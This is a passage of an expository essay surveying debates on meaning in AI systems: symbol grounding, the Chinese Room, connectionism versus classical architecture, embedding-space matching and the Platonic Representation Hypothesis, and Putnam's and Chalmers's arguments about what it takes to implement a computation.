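3. The patterns in a subsymbolic system do have internal structure, and it reflects what they stand for.

If all this is right, anyone who wants a program whose states have meaning of their own should look below the level of symbols. Chalmers here uses "meaning" for something a system could have regardless of its surroundings, as a brain in a vat might. Connecting a token to real elephants would not supply this kind of meaning.

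The claim about classical tokens is correct for single atoms, but classical programs also combine atoms into expressions. Chalmers considers the expression (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT) and answers that its structure shows only how its parts combine; nothing in the expression makes it about elephants rather than apples.

This answer works less well for numbers. The numeral 13 is an expression made of two digits. Each digit is an arbitrary mark, yet a program with a table of sums for pairs of digits and a rule for carrying can add numerals of any length. So a classical program can represent thirteen with a structure it uses to calculate, using only opaque tokens and rules for combining them. We can read Yudkowsky's byte the same way, with 0 and 1 as the tokens. His example is a good reason to want structure beneath the name THIRTEEN, but no reason to prefer the kind of structure found in networks.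 The case for networks depends on concepts like "elephant", for which nobody has found a notation as good as decimal numerals are for numbers.

Searle's version of the second claim was broader, holding that formal rules are never sufficient for meaning. Chalmers thinks the brain is a counterexample, because neurons fire according to physical laws that don't involve meaning, yet brains have meaningful states. He therefore limits the claim to rules and meanings at the same level. For example, someone who can rearrange the nouns and verbs of an unknown language by rule does not thereby understand those words. Here the rules and the meanings both apply to words.

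Even the limited claim has a serious rival, the view that tokens get their meanings from how they interact with one another. Chalmers calls this the most promising reply open to defenders of symbolic AI. He thinks it would require revising Newell and Simon's hypothesis, because meaning would then belong to patterns of interaction rather than to single atoms. The best case for the reply is arithmetic, where relations alone can be enough to identify the number behind each token, as the renamed table of sums showed. Being able to decode a token doesn't mean that the token has a meaning for the program. But the limited claim includes the word "never", and Chalmers stops short of endorsing it.

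To support the claim about networks, he compares swapping two representations in a LISP program with swapping them in a network. A programmer can exchange the names ELEPHANT and DOG in the program without any effect. If we exchange the patterns for elephant and dog in a network, it stops working properly, and changing the connections to compensate will disturb its other representations. The structure of the patterns also helps the network generalise. A new animal that resembles an elephant gets a similar pattern, so much of what the network does with elephants also applies to the new animal.

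However, the swap doesn't treat the two systems alike. The LISP programmer changes the names everywhere. An equally thorough change to a neural network would shuffle the order of the units in a layer and move each unit's connections with it. Every activation vector in that layer would then have its numbers in a different order, but the network would give the same output for every input. The list of numbers for "elephant" is therefore as arbitrary as the name ELEPHANT. The shuffle preserves the relations among the patterns, such as which ones are close together. A semantic net has to store these similarities as links, whereas a neural network has them in the patterns and uses them without further rules. This is an advantage, but it makes meaning depend on relations among representations, much as the rival account of tokens does.

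The swap test is also too easy to pass. If we exchange the codes for thirteen and six and leave the adding circuit alone, 13 + 1 comes out as 7. The bytes have the kind of structure Chalmers asks for, but the adder has no concept of thirteen. So even if meaning requires structure below the symbol, that structure isn't enough for meaning.

### The "mere implementation" dispute

Fodor and Pylyshyn, the best-known critics of connectionism, accepted that networks might describe the brain correctly but denied that this mattered much to psychology. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they call a level cognitive if its states encode properties of the world. A theory of the mind has to explain how those states interact. Everyone agrees that one can build a symbol-manipulating machine out of a network, so the mind could be such a machine even if the brain is a network. Connectionism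 might then explain only how the brain implements it.

They suggest testing arguments in favour of networks by asking whether the same thing is true of an ordinary computer's hardware. Connectionists pointed out, for example, that the brain does many things at once. But so do the circuits of an ordinary computer, where electrical activity goes on almost everywhere at every moment, even while the machine runs a program one step at a time. They apply the same test to Hofstadter's active symbols. Any symbol in a physical machine is active in some sense, so evidence is needed to show that the activity belongs in a theory of thought.

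Their positive argument is that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. Someone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. This is what one would expect if thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts that can change places.

Smolensky agrees that his research programme would have failed if networks merely implemented symbolic programs. But that would require an exact and complete set of rules at the conceptual level, and he thinks intuitive skills have only approximate ones. He compares the conceptual level to classical mechanics and the level below it to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is a good approximation for large objects, and quantum mechanics explains why it works and where it fails.

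A young child says "went", later says "goed" or "wented", and eventually returns to "went". If the child had stored the rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it would be odd to lose it. In a neural network model of this learning, the same connections handle every verb. They can produce "went" while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular, but as regular verbs accumulate, the connections that add "-ed" grow strong enough to produce "goed" instead. More practice then strengthens the exception, and "went" returns. "Add -ed" is a fair summary of most of what the network does, although the network contains no such rule.

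The evidence from this network is weaker than it looks. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on ten verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more at once, most of them regular. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that children's experience of verbs does not change so abruptly.

Departures from a rule also prove little by themselves. The warehouse adder gets 200 + 100 wrong, but nobody concludes that it isn't adding. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about people, whose behaviour always depends on the medium as well as the rules. Noise, fatigue and limited memory could make a perfectly classical mind look approximate. Smolensky therefore needs cases in which one mechanism produces both the behaviour that fits the rule and the behaviour that doesn't, and in which no exact set of higher-level rules, however elaborate, would do as well. His wording leaves some doubt about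 whether such rules don't exist or are just too hard for researchers to work out.

Other writers thought that the dispute had conflated several questions. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that many connectionists were trying to build structured representations, so the dispute could not mainly be about whether the mind has them. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* separates the question of whether a network implements some language-like system from whether that system is one a theorist had already described, since a network could turn out to contain a new kind of language of thought.

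Three decades after his first paper, Chalmers drew the distinction that makes best sense of this, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. The representational hypothesis is that thought has language-like structure in what it represents. For example, the thought that Biden is president combines a representation of Biden with one of being president, and each can recur in other thoughts. The computational hypothesis is that these representations are also the medium of computation, the smallest items that mental processes operate on. Chalmers accepts the representational hypothesis, which he considers hard to deny, and rejects the computational one.

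Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about John and Mary supports the first hypothesis, which a subsymbolic system can satisfy. Chalmers thinks language models arguably do. The vectors for "thirteen" and "crates" are separate parts that can recur in other phrases, but the computation operates on the individual numbers inside them.

Chalmers also disputes the word "implementation". In the usual sense, one algorithm implements another if it is a more detailed version with the same inputs and outputs. For example, a circuit that adds bits column by column implements whole-number addition, up to the limit of its size. Chalmers says that the most interesting neural networks never implement symbolic algorithms in this way, and he cites the success of deep learning as strong evidence. Networks can operate on a whole pattern without first taking it apart. In experiments he published in 1990, a network turned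 the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive form.

The success of deep learning shows that builders don't need a symbolic algorithm. It is harder to show that trained networks never follow one, because a network trained on a narrow task might learn a procedure that someone could write down exactly. This may vary between networks, and even between two skills of the same network.

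### Real patterns and convenient summaries

If the rules at a higher level are only approximate, that level may be real or just a convenient way for people to talk. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test in his essay "Real Patterns" (1991). A pattern is real if some description of the data uses it and is shorter than a list of every item.

Dennett illustrates this with six frames of 900 dots each. Every frame began as a row of five black squares separated by white ones, and a program then reversed some of the dots at random. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If one dot in a hundred is reversed, the most efficient record of the exceptions takes only about 73 bits, plus a few more to describe the squares. If a quarter are reversed, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so describing the squares still saves some bits. If half are reversed, it saves none, and no pattern remains.

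By this standard, the integer level of the eight-bit adder is real, because one short rule replaces a table with a row for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of input bytes. The rule "add -ed" is also real, since it shortens any list of English past tenses, even with all the irregular verbs listed as exceptions. A higher level can therefore be approximate and still be a real feature of the system. Even if Smolensky is right that there are no exact rules for concepts in a network, it does not follow that talk of concepts is a fiction.

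Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A group of five cells called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. The rules apply only to single cells, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where one will be in a thousand steps with almost no work. The prediction fails if something gets in the glider's way, but Dennett thinks the saving in effort is often worth the risk. He applies the same reasoning to beliefs. By attributing beliefs to people, we can predict what they will do without knowing anything about their neurons. He also accepts that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each making different errors in prediction, and that there may be no fact about which of them is right.

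Dennett's test for real patterns is less useful for deciding whether something is a representation. Tree rings pass it, since they make a cross-section of the trunk much easier to describe, but they represent nothing to the tree.

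## The symbol grounding problem

A pattern can be real without standing for anything, so something else must connect a representation to what it represents. Grounding is whatever makes that connection without relying on an outside interpreter. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a program that only manipulates symbols has no grounding, and that people supply any meaning they find in it.

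### Harnad's argument

Harnad's definition of a symbol system has eight parts. The system has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, specify how to combine and recombine tokens based only on their shapes. Some tokens are atoms and others are strings of atoms. People can interpret the whole system so that all its tokens, strings and rules make sense together.

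This excludes systems such as a thermostat, which behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" but contains no tokens that state the rule. It excludes the eight-bit adder for the same reason, because the adder's column rule is in the wiring. A semantic net with a node THIRTEEN and a stored rule about "greater than" links qualifies.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

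1. A symbol system handles its tokens by their shapes alone.
2. The shapes are arbitrary, so a token's shape doesn't show what the token stands for.
3. Anything else the system holds about a token, such as a definition, consists of more tokens.
4. People can interpret the tokens as standing for things, but then the meaning comes from the people, as it does with a printed book.
5. The meanings of people's own thoughts don't depend on an interpreter in this way.

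So thinking can't consist only of manipulating symbols. In Harnad's word, the meaning of such symbols is "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

To support the third step, he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" leads to the words for "striped" and "horse", whose entries lead only to more words. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be difficult but perhaps possible. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts, but they already had a language and knew a lot about the world. He thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read as well.

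Language models have since learned to write good Chinese largely from text, so text can teach a system far more than the dictionary comparison suggests. But the argument was about what symbols mean, not what a system can do with them. Harnad makes the same distinction in a footnote, saying that if symbols alone can produce all the performance that AI researchers want, there is no reason to demand that the symbols have meanings of their own. In his view, grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, although he suspected that it would also make machines perform better, especially in robotics and vision.

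### The Chinese Room

Harnad's other example, which is the source of the argument, is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a closed room with a book of rules in English. People pass in sheets of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other shapes, which a Chinese speaker outside reads as fluent answers. Searle knows no Chinese and learns none. A computer running the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

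Searle later reduced his argument to three premises, which Chalmers quotes: formal structure is not enough for meaning, minds have meaningful contents, and programs are purely formal. If all three are true, running a program is never enough for having a mind.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole, including the rules and the paper, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Chalmers suspects that this confuses two systems that are in the same place. He adds that a person might need years to produce a single answer by hand, and that our intuitions about something so complicated tend to be unreliable.

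Addition shows that the systems reply has some force. Suppose a clerk receives strings of two marks and applies the adder's column rule to them without knowing that the marks are digits. The room adds even though the clerk doesn't know it, so a system can have an ability that the person working inside it is unaware of. However, adding only requires giving the right outputs, and Searle denies that this is enough for understanding.

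Another objection is that the room needs cameras and limbs so that its symbols respond to real things. Searle called this the robot reply. He rejected it because he thought even a brain in a vat would have meaningful thoughts, which would mean that connections to the world aren't what gives thoughts their meaning. Harnad disagrees, and thinks a machine that could do everything people do with both objects and words would have grounded symbols, though he admits it might still have no subjective experience of meaning.

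Chalmers replies by distinguishing the units that a program computes with from the units that have meaning. If the program simulates a neural network, Searle would be multiplying activation values. Nobody expects a single activation value to mean anything, but the patterns these values form might still have meaning. Chalmers makes the same point against Harnad, arguing that representations might be grounded even if no computational token is. This weakens the case that programs can't understand, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network does.

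He also distinguishes two kinds of grounding. Causal grounding connects representations to things outside the system, while internal grounding gives them enough structure of their own to have content.

### From senses to names

Harnad's proposed solution starts with two human abilities. Discrimination is telling whether two things differ and by how much. Identification is giving the same name to every member of a category.

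Discrimination needs only iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. To compare two horses, the system lays one copy over the other and registers the mismatch. Copies aren't enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A horse seen from the side may look more like a mule seen from the side than like the same horse seen from the front.

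The system therefore filters the copies down to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything it might confuse with them. The result is a categorical representation. Harnad expected that a neural network could learn the filter from copies paired with feedback about the correct name. The system can then produce "horse" whenever it sees a horse. Harnad doesn't count this as meaning yet, and calls the names an "inert taxonomy" because they can't combine into statements.

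In the last step, the names combine into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, a teacher can tell the system that a zebra is a horse with stripes. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two names, and the system could identify the first zebra it sees from the description alone. The Chinese dictionary has the same definition, but here "horse" and "stripes" are connected to something other than words.

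Number words fit Harnad's scheme fairly well. Few people can recognise thirteen crates at a glance, so "thirteen" probably has no feature detector. But a system with grounded names for "one" and "one more" could define "thirteen" in terms of them, and could connect that description to the crates by counting. Harnad requires only that some set of names connects directly to the senses, and "horse" need not be among them.

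In 1990 the learned filter was the least certain part of Harnad's proposal. Neural networks now identify objects in photographs very well, so building such a filter is no longer the main difficulty. A harder question is whether a detector determines what a name stands for. Harnad discusses a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which looks the same. He takes it to show that people can improve their detectors while the word keeps its meaning. But if the early detector had determined what "gold" stood for, fool's gold would have counted as gold. For calling it "gold" to be a mistake, something besides the detector must make the word stand for only the original metal.

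### Starting from the wrong end

Yudkowsky thinks the phrase "symbol grounding" suggests the wrong order of work, in which a designer first builds the symbols and then grounds them. He mentions designs that loosely attach a traditional semantic net to a neural network for sensing and movement. In his view, the problem arises because designers collapse the levels of organisation by implementing a concept directly as a token and leaving out the layers that human concepts are made from. A BUTTERFLY token that gets its meaning from links to other tokens is not a pattern that can recognise a butterfly.

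He distinguishes this from another common mistake, programming in what a system ought to learn. He expects that a butterfly recogniser written by hand, even by someone who understood the levels, would still be a poor concept. It would lack, for example, stored memories of particular butterflies and the overlap with other visual categories such as fluttering.

His story about arithmetic shows why adding sensors may not help. In it, philosophers discuss a "number grounding problem" and say that the token THIRTY-SEVEN has meaning because it refers to thirty-seven objects. Suppose engineers attach a camera that counts apples and activates the matching token. The program can now distinguish thirteen apples from twelve, which an adder can't do. But it still has to look up the sum of twenty-one and sixteen, because the camera hasn't given the tokens any parts for an adding rule to work on.

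The same example also shows a limit of the diagnosis. An adder has the lower level that the expert system lacks, but it still has no connection to apples or crates. In Chalmers's terms, the camera supplies causal grounding and the bits supply something closer to internal grounding. Restoring a missing level solves both problems only if that level includes the senses, as it does in Yudkowsky's own design.

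Harnad would accept much of this. He too rejects a self-contained symbolic module that engineers can connect to cameras afterwards, and writes that there is "only one viable route from sense to symbols", which starts with sensory input. His larger disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how concepts combine. Harnad defines "zebra" as a string, "horse" and "stripes", that picks out anything satisfying both the horse detector and the stripes detector. This works for zebras but not for a stone lion, because nothing is both a lion and made of stone. Understanding "stone lion" requires keeping the lion's shape and discarding its fur and appetite. Yudkowsky's triangular light bulb requires a similar adjustment, which is why he wants the inner patterns of concepts to interact when their names combine.

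Both writers also share McDermott's worry about wishful mnemonics. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "naming-makes-it-so fallacy". Harnad compares it to a hall of mirrors, in which programmers see their own meanings reflected in the symbols. He describes a program that answers questions about a scene sensibly for a while, but then turns out not to "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Readers had assumed the program had this knowledge because they saw the word TELEPHONE, but nobody had put it in.

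### The renaming test

Removing the names from a semantic net leaves its pattern of links. Yudkowsky's claim about G0025 implies that this pattern wouldn't show whether the token had meant "hamburger" or "chair".

A very small net supports him.

| Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|
| HAMBURGER is-a FOOD | G0025 R7 G0031 |
| HAMBURGER has-part BUN | G0025 R2 G0048 |
| CHAIR is-a FURNITURE | G0019 R7 G0052 |
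| CHAIR has-part SEAT | G0019 R2 G0060 |

Swapping the two halves of the net leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so no method could determine from that pattern which half is about hamburgers.

Adding the fact that a bun is a food, which becomes G0048 R7 G0031, breaks the symmetry because G0025 is now the only node with a part in the same category as itself. Someone who knows that buns are food and that seats aren't furniture can work out that G0025 is the hamburger, at least if they know which six things the net describes. Without that knowledge, they can see that G0025 and G0019 differ, but not what either is.

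So decoding needs a pattern without symmetries and a second body of knowledge to compare it with. The Martian who decoded the table of sums had both, since he already knew arithmetic, and so did Harnad's cryptologists. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore right about small or symmetrical nets, and about readers who have nothing to compare a net with, but too strong for nets in general. How well the comparison works in practice depends on how similar two independently acquired bodies of knowledge are. Researchers can now measure this with trained neural networks, which give a degree of similarity for every pair of items instead of a few links.

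### Matching vectors without a dictionary

Suppose a vision model places its vectors for cats and dogs 3 units apart, dogs and aeroplanes 8 apart, and cats and aeroplanes 9 apart. A language model has vectors for the corresponding three words, but someone has renamed them A, B and C. The distance from A to C is 3.2, from A to B 8.5, and from B to C 9.4. A and C are the close pair, so B must be the aeroplane. B is nearer to A than to C, so A is the dog and C is the cat. Comparing the distances recovers the labels without any examples of pictures paired with words.

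Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with 33 vision models and 27 language models on four datasets. They averaged the vectors for each category, then looked for the assignment of words to images that best matched the distances between word vectors to the distances between image vectors. The number of possible assignments grows from six for three categories to 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty. Even a leading commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 categories, so they developed a faster approximate method.

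For many sets of categories, they found matches that were clearly better than chance. But the accuracy depended heavily on the categories, and they had to devise a way of choosing sets that were likely to match well. Blind matching is therefore possible for some vocabularies, but this is far from a general method for labelling images.

Results are much stronger between two text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a whole passage into one vector, which search engines use to find similar passages. Different models give the same passage completely different vectors. The researchers trained a translator called vec2vec on a million vectors from each of two models, using different passages for each model.

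The translator moves vectors from either model into a shared space and out again into the space of the other model. Its training uses four tests, none of which needs a matched pair:

- A separate network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out almost unchanged.
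- So should a vector that goes to the other model's space and back.
- Two passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

To evaluate the translator, Jha and colleagues translated the vector of a new text and ranked thousands of real vectors in the target space by how close they were to the result. The table shows how often the correct vector ranked first. The first three rows cover only pairs of models built on different base networks, since models with the same base can be similar enough to match without translation.

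| Texts | Candidates per text | Correct one ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| As in training, to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

In the first row, a standard matching method almost never found the correct vector, even though it received vectors of the same texts from both models. This makes vec2vec's success impressive, but it is also fragile. In one test with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The published results come from the best of several runs. For one pair of models, accuracy was still 81% with only 50,000 vectors from one of the models, but it fell to 1% with 10,000.

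The method can help someone who steals a database of vectors but not the model that produced them. The thief can translate the vectors into the space of a model they do have, then use existing tools to reconstruct the text. In a test on 50 emails from the energy company Enron, this revealed some information about as many as 80% of them, depending on the models.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

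Jha and colleagues present their work as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's view that physical objects are shadows of ideal forms.

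Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they listed the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. They then calculated the overlap, which is the fraction of the listed images whose captions were also listed. Chance would give an overlap of about 0.01. The overlap was higher for more capable language models.

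*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since questioned whether such scores show convergence, because larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Some measures compare all the distances in two spaces at once, and these give higher scores to vectors with more dimensions, even if the vectors are random. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score.

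To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions for 204 pairs of models, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for overlap between lists of neighbours. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which things are close together, but not in the distances between them, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle.

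Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even that the agreement is very local. Among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be vehicles of any kind. With millions of images, a vision model can find other cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. The overlap between one vision model's ten nearest neighbours and one language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable when the neighbour lists were always 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

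In the most recent reply, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the critics used tests of different strictness. The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer to the original item than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the stricter test explains at least part of the fall in overlap. They also traced the loss of the global trend partly to the correction itself. For one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. With a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected trend kept its direction. The reply does not fully defend either side, and these results leave open whether models converge globally.

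*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates the pattern of relations between items from the distances between them. It looks for shared structure both in items' nearest neighbours and in the shortest network of links that joins all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the network links shared by a vision model and a language model join an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of the network's apparent evidence of larger-scale agreement repeats what was already known from the neighbour lists.

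Another difficulty is that networks can resemble each other before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that randomly initialised models were more similar to each other than trained ones were. Schnaus and colleagues also report that correct pairings of images and text scored higher than shuffled ones even in untrained networks. An untrained network has no model of reality, so this similarity must come from the architecture or the inputs.

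### From vectors to things

Even a perfect match between two embedding spaces would connect vectors only to other vectors. Matching a dictionary written entirely in Chinese with one written entirely in Hungarian, using only the pattern of cross-references, would produce a Chinese–Hungarian dictionary, which would help only people who already read one of the languages. Similarly, the thief who stole the database of email embeddings can learn what the emails say because he can already read the output of his own model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that without some criterion for what fixes the content of a representation, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of reality. It suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

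Matching words with images could achieve more, because a vision model's vectors depend on light from real objects, as Harnad's iconic representations do. A word matched with the vectors for horses would gain an indirect link to horses, but the camera and the vision model would supply that link, and the match would only pass it on. The evidence for matching is also weakest in this case, since vision and language models agree mainly about broad categories. That agreement might be enough to tell a hamburger from a chair, but probably not thirteen from twelve, because pictures of thirteen crates and of twelve look almost the same, and the two words appear in very similar sentences.

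## Correspondences that exist only for the observer

Researchers who match two sets of vectors look for a mapping that fits. If any mapping were allowed, they could find one for almost any two systems, and they would learn nothing about either system from the fit. Philosophers debated this problem about computers in the 1980s and 1990s, and it has come up again in research on the internals of neural networks.

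### A rock that adds six

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument step by step.

Putnam assumed that an object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because outside radiation is always altering it slightly. So we can label a rock's states in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 as s1 to s7. His example program alternates between two states, A and B. The last column below shows a second program, which stores a number in one byte and adds six to it every minute.

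| Minute | Rock | Switching program | Adding program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | 13 |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | 19 |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | 25 |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | 31 |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | 37 |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | 43 |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | 49 |

For the switching program, let a be the physical state of being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and let b be the state of being in s2, s4 or s6. The rock then alternates between a and b, as the program requires. For the adding program, let s1 stand for 13, s2 for 19, and so on. Under this mapping, the rock has done six sums correctly.

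Whoever filled in the last column did the calculation, as with a code made of random names. But Putnam's rock meets a definition of running a program that many people had accepted, which requires only that the object's states follow one another in the order the program prescribes. Putnam was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, because if he was right, a rock runs that program too.

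In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall had the same form as the program. He concluded, more broadly than Putnam, that people assign computations to objects and never discover them there. Mass and gravity are physical features, he argued, but nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it as one.

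### Newman's objection and Kripke's quus

In 1927, Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not the nature of the things or the relations. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only this structure tells us little more than how many things there are.

Suppose we know only that the world contains three things that some relation orders the way "greater than" orders 11, 12 and 13. In mathematics, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so the pairs (cloud, lorry), (lorry, spoon) and (cloud, spoon) give a cloud, a lorry and a spoon the required structure. Any other three things can be ordered the same way, so all we really know is that at least three things exist. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

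One way to avoid this result is to specify the relation in advance. "Heavier than" puts the lorry above the spoon regardless of anyone's theory. Schnaus and colleagues did something similar when they fixed the measure of distance before matching words with images.

Saul Kripke found the same freedom in rules. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, he imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and who now has to work out 68 + 57. Kripke then defined an operation called quus:

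x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the sums this person has ever done fit quus as well as they fit plus. So what makes it true that they meant addition by "plus", and that they should now answer 125 instead of 5?

A natural answer is that they were always disposed to say 125. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, reply that a sceptic can ask the same question about the disposition. The eight-bit adder shows the same difficulty without involving minds. It always gives 44 for 200 + 100. We can describe the same circuit as an adder that fails on large sums, or as a device that flawlessly performs a different operation, under which 200 and 100 make 44. Kripke's own solution was that an answer is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers. This suits the adder quite well, since its users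 are the people who call 44 an error.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched a single run of the program, while a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. Some other critics objected that "s1, s3, s5 or s7" isn't a natural physical state. Chalmers doesn't rely on that argument, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

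The rock fails in two ways. First, its step from 31 to 37 wasn't reliable, because the rock might never have reached s5 if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. Second, the program's table also has entries for numbers that didn't come up. For example, 14 should be followed by 20, but no state of the rock stands for 14.

Chalmers therefore requires a mapping that covers every state of the automaton. He also requires that, for every transition in the table, if the object were in a state that maps to the first entry, this would cause it to move to a state that maps to the second. Such conditionals, about what would happen in cases that may never arise, are called counterfactuals.

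He then shows that even this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. An observer can let the clock's ticks stand for 13, 19, 25 and so on when the dial is at its first position, and for 14, 20, 26 and so on when it is at its second. Since the program keeps its number in one byte, a long enough run from 13 passes through every odd value, and one from 14 passes through every even value. Every transition in the table therefore happens reliably, including those nobody ever sees. By this method, any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

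Chalmers concluded that such automata are the wrong models for a mind because their states have no parts. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012; written in 1993) replaces them with combinatorial-state automata. Each state of such a machine is a list of components, such as the bits in a register, and each component has its own rule that determines its next value. To implement the machine, an object must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. If the machine takes inputs, the object must also respond correctly to every possible input.

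These conditions are very hard to meet by accident. For a machine with 1,000 components of ten possible values each, Chalmers counts at least 10^1000 transitions that the object has to get right. Even the eight-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of input bytes, and for each pair only one of 256 possible output bytes is correct. If the codes for the bytes are fixed, a device that responded at random would have about one chance in 10^157,826 of getting every output right.

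So the adder adds in a sense that the rock doesn't, and this part of the triviality argument fails. Searle expected a repair like this and thought it wouldn't help, because someone still has to decide which physical states count as 0 and 1. He is right that the labels are a choice, but once we have chosen them, whether the device behaves as the table requires is a fact about the device, and no convenient choice of labels will make a wall do so.

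Chalmers accepts that, on his account, one object can run several programs at once, and gives the example of his own computer running a text editor and a clock. A harder case arises when two people read the same parts differently. If a gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, it computes "and" for someone who reads high as 1, and "or" for someone who reads high as 0. Both readings pass every counterfactual test. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that such simultaneous implementations undermine the claim that running the right program is enough for a mind, because one object might implement the programs of two different minds.

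In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues only that, over a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of a program's execution, the sequence of states the program passes through on one particular input. The rock does at least this. Whether that matters depends on what the mapping is for. Someone who thinks experience depends only on what actually happens in a brain may have to take seriously the possibility that the rock has experiences. But to explain how a calculator adds, we need a mapping that also covers sums nobody has entered.

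Chalmers also deliberately leaves meaning out of his definition. The causal pattern that the adder implements doesn't determine whether its bytes stand for crates or votes, or whether 44 is a mistake when the inputs are 200 and 100. Counterfactuals about what the adder would do with those inputs don't answer Kripke's question of what it ought to do.

### Four grades of binding

AI researchers have often defined knowledge as a mapping between data structures and the outside world. Yudkowsky thinks this definition is easy to abuse, because the mapping may exist "entirely in the mind of the programmer". He calls the connection between a model and reality a "binding" and distinguishes four grades, each harder to fake than the one before.

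| Grade | What the system does | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Its contents map onto features of the world | The stored total is 18 when there are eighteen crates |
| Predictive | It correctly predicts future events | It forecasts eleven crates on Friday, and on Friday there are eleven |
| Decisive | It predicts the effects of several possible actions and picks the best | It compares orders of zero, ten and forty crates and chooses ten, which avoids both a shortage and an overflow |
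| Manipulative | It describes a desirable future and invents actions that lead to it | To make room for forty crates, it plans to clear two shelves and split the delivery |

At the decisive grade, a system needs only a short list of actions and can try out each one in its model. At the manipulative grade, there are too many possible actions to try, so the system has to work backwards from the goal.

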